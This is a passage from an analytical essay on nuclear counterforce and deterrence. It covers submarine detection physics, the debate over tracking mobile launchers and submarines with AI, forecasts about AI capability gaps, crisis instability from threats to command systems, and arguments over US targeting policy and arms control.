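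Outside experts had doubted that any of this could work on a large scale. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. But Lieber and Press write that during periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Long and Green are slightly more cautious, saying that many in the Navy felt able to target "a substantial portion" of the force. Their strongest testimony is from Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s and recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines individually and had an attack submarine following those at sea. This is one commander's recollection, and most of the signals intelligence that could confirm it remains classified.

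The Soviet Union first avoided this problem with longer-range missiles. From the 1970s, its Delta-class submarines could reach the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. Those waters were also too shallow for the deep sound channel, so SOSUS could not detect even the fairly loud Deltas from far away. The Americans responded with ships that towed long listening arrays, portable networks of seabed sensors, and attempts to pick up the Deltas as they left port.

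Later Soviet submarines were also much quieter. Cote's history of this contest, *The Third Battle*, calls 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" for American submarine hunters and the following decade one of "Acoustic Parity". Press takes the earlier period as a warning that a submarine force can become easy to find without its owner noticing. Moscow often did not know which side was ahead. This is good reason to distrust confident claims that submarines are safe. But as Ludvik says in his review, the Cold War data show how vulnerable submarines were and could become, but not how vulnerable they are now.

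### The distance at which sonar can hear a submarine

Alvin Saperstein of Wayne State University rejected the whole argument in a 2018 letter. He wrote that Lieber and Press had not established any significant threat to submarine-launched missiles, and that under the known laws of physics enough submarines would survive to retaliate with devastating force. Lieber and Press answered that submarines had not been inherently secure in the past and probably would not be in the future. New American submarines will have to evade sensors developed over the next 30 to 40 years. They thought Russia and China faced an even harder task because the United States leads in undersea warfare.

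Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press never estimated the greatest distance at which an enemy could detect an American submarine by passive acoustics, though any plan to trail and destroy the submarines that way depends on it. In their view, Lieber and Press simply assumed that better listening and data processing would help the hunter again, as they had helped against Soviet boats. Snyder and Pelopidas start from a 1980s estimate that an American Ohio-class submarine gave off 90 to 110 decibels of noise.

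The standard sonar equation shows why this matters. A passive sonar can detect a submarine when

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

SL is the submarine's noise level, TL the loss as the sound travels, NL the background noise, AG the gain from using many microphones together, and DT the margin needed for detection. All are in decibels. If sound spreads evenly in every direction, TL is 20 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres. Suppose the background noise is 70 decibels, the gain is 20 and the required margin is zero. The sonar could detect a 110-decibel submarine up to 1,000 metres away, but a 90-decibel one only up to 100 metres away.

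These inputs are only illustrative, and a good sound channel can carry noise much farther. But in this calculation, the 20-decibel spread in the estimate alone changes the distance by a factor of ten. Better equipment can recover some of the lost distance. In ideal conditions, ten times as many microphones add 10 decibels, which roughly triples the distance. These gains are limited because ocean noise fluctuates and a more sensitive setting produces more false alarms.

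Recent research mostly supports Snyder and Pelopidas. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI processing of passive sonar signals could improve detection. He expects gradual gains and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Press is more hopeful about quantum sensors, which measure very faint physical effects, and writes that even sceptics expect fairly mature systems in roughly a decade. But these sensors may not matter much, because, according to Sanchez's summary for a talk at MIT, they do not address what currently limits detection. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that climate change is reducing the range at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the areas studied in the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

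Lieber and Press could fairly answer that Sanchez's assessment of AI relies on unclassified research, and that outside experts underestimated secret programmes once before. But the Soviet boats in the Navy's best years were loud, and a hunter today has to start with a much fainter signal.

### American, Russian and Chinese submarines

A hunter that can find a submarine near its port and stay with it does not have to search the whole ocean. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why this favours the United States. American missile submarines are extremely difficult to detect and can disappear into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, usually without escorts. A listening post with a range of 10 kilometres would cover about 314 square kilometres, so it would take some 64,000 of them to cover 20 million square kilometres. With a range of 1 kilometre, it would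 take more than six million.

Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, and they leave from ports close to American allies. Both countries therefore keep most of them near home, in protected waters called bastions. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China is thought to use the South China and Yellow Seas. An American attack submarine that follows them there risks meeting mines, aircraft, surface ships and other submarines. The United States also had 50 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and it would need them for many other tasks in a war.

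Stefanick expects the defenders to gain more from new technology, because seabed sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast. He concludes that submarines will probably give all three countries a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. This conflicts with Lieber and Press's 2018 view of Russia and China. In 2023 Press took a less sweeping position. He wrote that survivability depends on the particular force, its crews and the state of undersea sensing, and advised governments to keep other nuclear weapons as well.

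The more submarines Russia or China has at sea, the harder it is for the United States to track all of them at once. If it had a 90% chance of keeping track of each one independently, it would have an 81% chance of tracking two at the same time but only a 59% chance of tracking five. Stefanick assumes that satellites can see submarines in port, so those would give little protection against a surprise attack. In a conventional war, Russia or China would have time to send more submarines to sea, but American attack submarines would also have time to sink them one by one.

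## Forecasts about artificial intelligence, crises and arms control

Tracking dozens of launchers or submarines at once produces more data than human analysts can sort. Artificial intelligence (AI) could help, but Lieber and Press have made only modest claims for it. Their International Security brief lists AI, data processing, communication, missile defence, anti-submarine warfare and cyber operations as advances that each add to the effect of better accuracy and sensing. Two years later, in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) added AI as a sixth sensing trend to the earlier five because it helps analysts sift data and identify targets. He repeated that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge.

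Press offers no forecast about AI in either text. The Dartmouth Review's *Nuclear Arms Control, AI, and Space* describes a campus discussion between Press and the former State Department official Mallory Stewart but, despite its title, attributes no view on AI to Press. Other people make the bolder claims about AI and disarming strikes, and some of them cite Lieber and Press.

### How AI could help find a launcher

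The first job is sorting images. Suppose a country has 30 mobile launchers among 100,000 large vehicles, and a program recognises 99% of launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. The program will flag about 30 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, so only about one in 34 flagged vehicles will be a launcher.

Combining signals greatly reduces false alarms. If a second kind of sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, only about 10 trucks will trigger both. But a launcher must also trigger both sensors to be detected, and the chance that all 30 do is about 55%. A better program would weigh the two signals instead of requiring them to agree, but would still have to trade false alarms against missed launchers.

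AI could also predict where a mobile launcher will go. A launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres after half an hour. A program trained on the force's usual roads and stopping places could rank the most likely locations, direct a drone or satellite to search them, and revise the ranking after each failed search.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks such methods, combined with drones, could track launchers in nearly real time. At sea, AI could suggest where to search for submarines and help hunters keep contact with them. His example is Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that sought to train programs to track better than people do.

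Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They do not say how much it helped in the search for launchers, most of which survived the war or soon returned to use. Continuous tracking of a whole dispersed nuclear force is still a projection. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that a disarming strike needs real-time information, which limits what improved data-sorting can achieve.

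### Deceiving the searcher

The side hiding its forces can attack the software as well as the sensors. Horowitz and colleagues describe two methods, spoofing and data poisoning. Spoofing gives a program an input designed to make it misidentify an object, often with high confidence. Data poisoning corrupts the examples used to train the program. Researchers have demonstrated both on machine-learning systems, but a launcher crew would have to fool several kinds of sensor without seeing the enemy's software.

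Ordinary decoys may be more practical. In the example above, the second sensor removed most false alarms only because the two sensors made different mistakes. A decoy with the right shape, heat and radio traffic would fool both. Fifty such decoys would leave the attacker with 80 targets instead of 30. The hider could also use AI to vary its routes and time its moves between satellite passes, which would spoil predictions based on its habits.

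The attacker also needs to know how often its system fails. Even a program that missed only 1% of launchers would have a 26% chance of overlooking at least one of 30. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 trials without a miss. Realistic trials would require an enemy force dispersed for war, and no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles.

### Could an AI lead make a disarming strike possible?

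Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most detailed recent forecast that AI could endanger nuclear deterrence. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived its first strike. Following Lieber and Press, he argues that accurate, low-yield weapons would cause little fallout. He estimates deaths in the tens of thousands and thinks leaders might accept that number.

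Pimpale's argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the side defending against missiles loses. Pimpale then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold saving, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. Interceptors in low orbit also spend most of their time out of reach of any given launch site, so a state would have to buy many to keep one within reach.

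The tenfold figure is doubtful. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48% of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51% on production. If AI made everything except production free, costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80% as well. Pimpale replies in part that components are expensive mainly because of their own engineering and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This may be true of many components, but a tenfold saving would require it to be true of most.

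Pimpale's plan for finding submarines also conflicts with Sanchez's finding that, of the technologies he examined, only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection. Pimpale relies more on radar that detects wakes and lasers that penetrate the water. He concedes that the lasers need clear weather and that only underwater drones could track a submarine continuously.

A rival would also have years to watch the satellites and interceptors go up. It could build more missiles, raise its alert level or sabotage the leader's AI programme. Pimpale accepts that a larger arsenal would work for a while but expects the rival to lose on cost eventually. This assumes that the leader keeps a wide advantage throughout construction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of an AI race would dominate the losers completely. They add that a country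 which expects a rival to gain such power has a reason to start a war before that happens.

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raise a political difficulty in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to stake American cities on a claim that nobody could fully test. Winter-Levy adds that once both sides have nuclear weapons, resolve matters more than the balance of forces.

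Lalwani allows that a very sudden leap in AI could change the calculation. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise mentions that a superintelligent system might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command system. The probability of such a weapon is hard to estimate because no one can yet describe it. Pimpale's forecast is more useful because it names mechanisms that others can check. So far, the checks make a disarming strike against a major power that keeps investing in its forces look unlikely by the mid-2030s.

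### How fear of a disarming strike can lead to nuclear use

A government may act on the fear of a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out. Luisa Rodriguez's summary of the same interview lists arms races, riskier deployments and shorter response times as dangers of AI even if deterrence holds. Press's 2019 essay describes how such fears could lead to nuclear use. The essay is mainly about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures leaders use to detect an attack and order a response.

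Press argues that NC3 may be more exposed than the weapons. Even the United States, with its dispersed system, probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets connected with missiles, submarines and bombers. Poorer countries have fewer such sites and can afford less protection for them. An attacker also does not need to destroy the system, because delaying the warning or the order to fire may give other weapons enough time to reach the launchers.

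The danger could begin in a conventional war. Almost every major American campaign since 1991 has opened with strikes on air-defence radars, military communications and leaders. Many nuclear states use some of the same radars and communication links for their nuclear forces, and the attacker may misjudge what a site is for. The state under attack then has to decide whether the strikes are part of a conventional campaign or the first stage of a disarming strike.

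A state that fears a disarming strike may send its launchers into the countryside. But an enemy could still paralyse the force by killing the few people able to order a launch. Dispersal therefore protects the force only if lower-ranking officers can also launch, which makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Meanwhile, the enemy sees launchers leaving their bases and emergency radio links coming on. Because these precautions look much like preparations to attack, they may provoke a disarming strike.

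The frightened government might also fire first. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, distinguishes two motives. A leader may expect an imminent attack and try to strike before it comes, or may simply fear losing the weapons if they stay unused. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of an expert meeting, applies the second motive to AI: a country might use its weapons if it believed an attacker's AI could find its hidden ones.

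Press thinks the pressure is greatest for states such as Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which plan to use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional defeat. Simple retaliation requires little more than one order to hit targets chosen in advance, but a limited strike in the middle of a war requires leaders to follow the fighting, know which of their weapons survive, get new instructions to them, and still be able to negotiate afterwards. Modest damage to the command system could make this impossible. Press writes that "it would be surprising if" a major conventional war in Korea "did not go nuclear". He considers the risk in the Baltic less serious but still very worrying, and thinks a US–China war in the western Pacific deserves serious study.

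AI could also add to the pressure through risky uses such as automated warning. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is that it can retaliate, the more likely it is to accept such uses. Programs that look for a missile attack must train largely on simulated data, since there are almost no real examples. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a malfunction. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed the warning on. Horowitz also points out that militaries test their systems strictly and that leaders want to keep control of escalation. He considers the evidence still too limited to show whether this caution will outweigh the pressure to accept risky uses.

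The absence of disarming strikes in past crises is only partly reassuring, because Ludvik also found that governments considering such attacks strongly preferred conventional weapons. Precise conventional missiles may therefore remove one reason for holding back. In 2025, India and Pakistan engaged in what Bunn calls the first large-scale air combat and missile strikes between nuclear-armed states. The fighting ended without nuclear use, but it was brief, and neither country was close to the kind of defeat that worries Press.

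### Does writing about vulnerability make it worse?

The physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked on national security in the Clinton White House, thinks Lieber and Press add to the danger they describe. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017), he argues that publicising a possible American first strike encourages Russian and Chinese analysts who already assume the worst. Such publicity could make a false alarm more believable in Moscow. A missile fired from the North Atlantic off Norway can reach Moscow in about 10 minutes, so Russian leaders who want to launch before it lands have almost no time to check whether an alarm is real.

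False alarms are common enough for this to matter. Von Hippel mentions a training tape that an American technician played without telling the warning centre, a faulty computer chip, and a Norwegian research rocket that Russia mistook for a submarine-launched missile in 1995. His best evidence that talk of vulnerability can provoke an enemy comes from 1961, when the Kennedy administration told Moscow it knew the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles. Von Hippel, following Daniel Ellsberg, says this drove the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev probably had other motives too, including defending Cuba, and a government statement carries more weight than a journal article.

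Russian and Chinese planners can calculate the accuracy of American warheads for themselves, so silence from academics would not reassure them much. Press and von Hippel largely agree about what frightened governments do but differ over the remedy. Von Hippel wants the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to give up launching on warning, while Lieber and Press see some value in being able to destroy an enemy's arsenal.

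### Arms cuts and American restraint

In the International Security brief, Lieber and Press warn that further nuclear cuts could be destabilising, because a treaty that limits only nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets for a disarming strike while the conventional weapons and sensors aimed at them keep improving.

In the earlier example of 200 silos, two modern warheads per silo gave the attacker a 13% chance of destroying them all. If a treaty halved both arsenals, the attacker would still have two warheads per silo but only 100 silos to hit, and its chance of destroying them all would rise to 37%. Negotiators could reduce the danger by cutting silo missiles first and keeping submarines, though Lieber and Press reply that no type of weapon is safe forever. Pimpale instead suggests limiting satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but admits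 that the leading country would have little reason to agree.

Lieber and Press see both benefits and risks in counterforce. It might discourage an enemy from starting or escalating a conventional war, and it could save lives if deterrence failed. It could also set off arms races and push other countries into deploying their weapons in dangerous ways. They expect American restraint to achieve little, since conventional war requires the same sensors and weapons.

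Press's own essay on command systems weakens this last point. The United States may be unable to avoid having weapons that could hit an enemy's command bunkers, but it can decide whether to hit them in the first week of a war. Sparing them would give up a military advantage, since attacks on command systems have contributed to one-sided American victories, but it might remove one of the main routes to nuclear use that Press describes.

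### Facing Russia and China together

In 2023 Lieber and Press proposed a different form of restraint. The United States aims its nuclear weapons only at military targets, even when planning retaliation for an attack on its own cities. Each new Chinese silo therefore adds a target. Planners also have to consider what they call the "third man in", the danger that China would threaten the United States after a war with Russia had used up or destroyed most American weapons.

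Lieber and Press use an example to show how much this policy increases the number of warheads the United States needs. If it only had to threaten cities with 100 powerful warheads, a force of about 1,000 might be enough, on the pessimistic assumption that only 10% would survive a first strike. If it instead had to hit 300 hardened military sites with two warheads each, it would need 6,000 at the same survival rate.

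They recommend a hybrid strategy in which the United States would keep its counterforce weapons for limited wars and for enemies with small arsenals, such as North Korea. It would threaten Russian or Chinese cities only to deter the most extreme attacks on American or allied cities. Without this change, they expected pressure to load one to two thousand stored warheads onto existing missiles and submarines when the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons.

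Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, rejects the advice on strategic, legal and moral grounds in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for "Tripolar" Deterrence* (2023). He argues that authoritarian leaders care most about their military power, their political control and perhaps their own lives, so threatening ordinary citizens may not deter them. He adds that a threat to destroy cities on behalf of an ally is hard to believe when the enemy could destroy American cities in return.

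Payne's second objection applies less to Lieber and Press than he implies. They reject a policy based only on threats to cities, partly because it would leave a president with poor options after a limited attack, and they keep counterforce for such cases. Payne also says they put arms limitation ahead of deterrence, but they claim that the hybrid may deter better than the present policy. His first objection is stronger, because Lieber and Press do not show that Russian or Chinese leaders would fear losing cities more than losing their armed forces and their hold on power.

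Payne also makes a good case that avoiding cities would greatly reduce casualties. Lieber and Press write that formally avoiding cities would do little, perhaps nothing, to reduce civilian deaths in a major war, because many military targets lie in or near them. Payne cites a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which estimated nearly 60 million casualties from up to 192 weapons aimed at Russian cities, compared with 11 to 17 million from about 1,300 weapons aimed at military targets. This large gap would narrow if planners included more military sites inside cities.

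Lieber and Press anticipated the legal objection. They say that the United States did not require its nuclear plans to follow the humanitarian rules protecting civilians until 2013, and that it led alliances successfully before then. Payne quotes guidance from 1974 that already ruled out targeting civilians as such. Both can be right, because a government may avoid aiming at civilians for decades before it treats this as a legal duty. But the 1974 guidance means that the hybrid would reverse a much older practice than Lieber and Press suggest.

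Payne doubts that the policy would slow an arms race. He cites a declassified Pentagon history that found no consistent pattern of action and reaction in Cold War arms building. His institute's *Proceedings November 2023* (2023) adds that Russia and China began their present expansions well before the current American modernisation. This is evidence that the modernisation did not start the competition, but weaker evidence about how the two countries would respond to another one or two thousand deployed American warheads. Even if Russia and China ignored American restraint completely, the hybrid would have one advantage, because the United States would no longer need extra warheads to punish an attack each time China built more silos.
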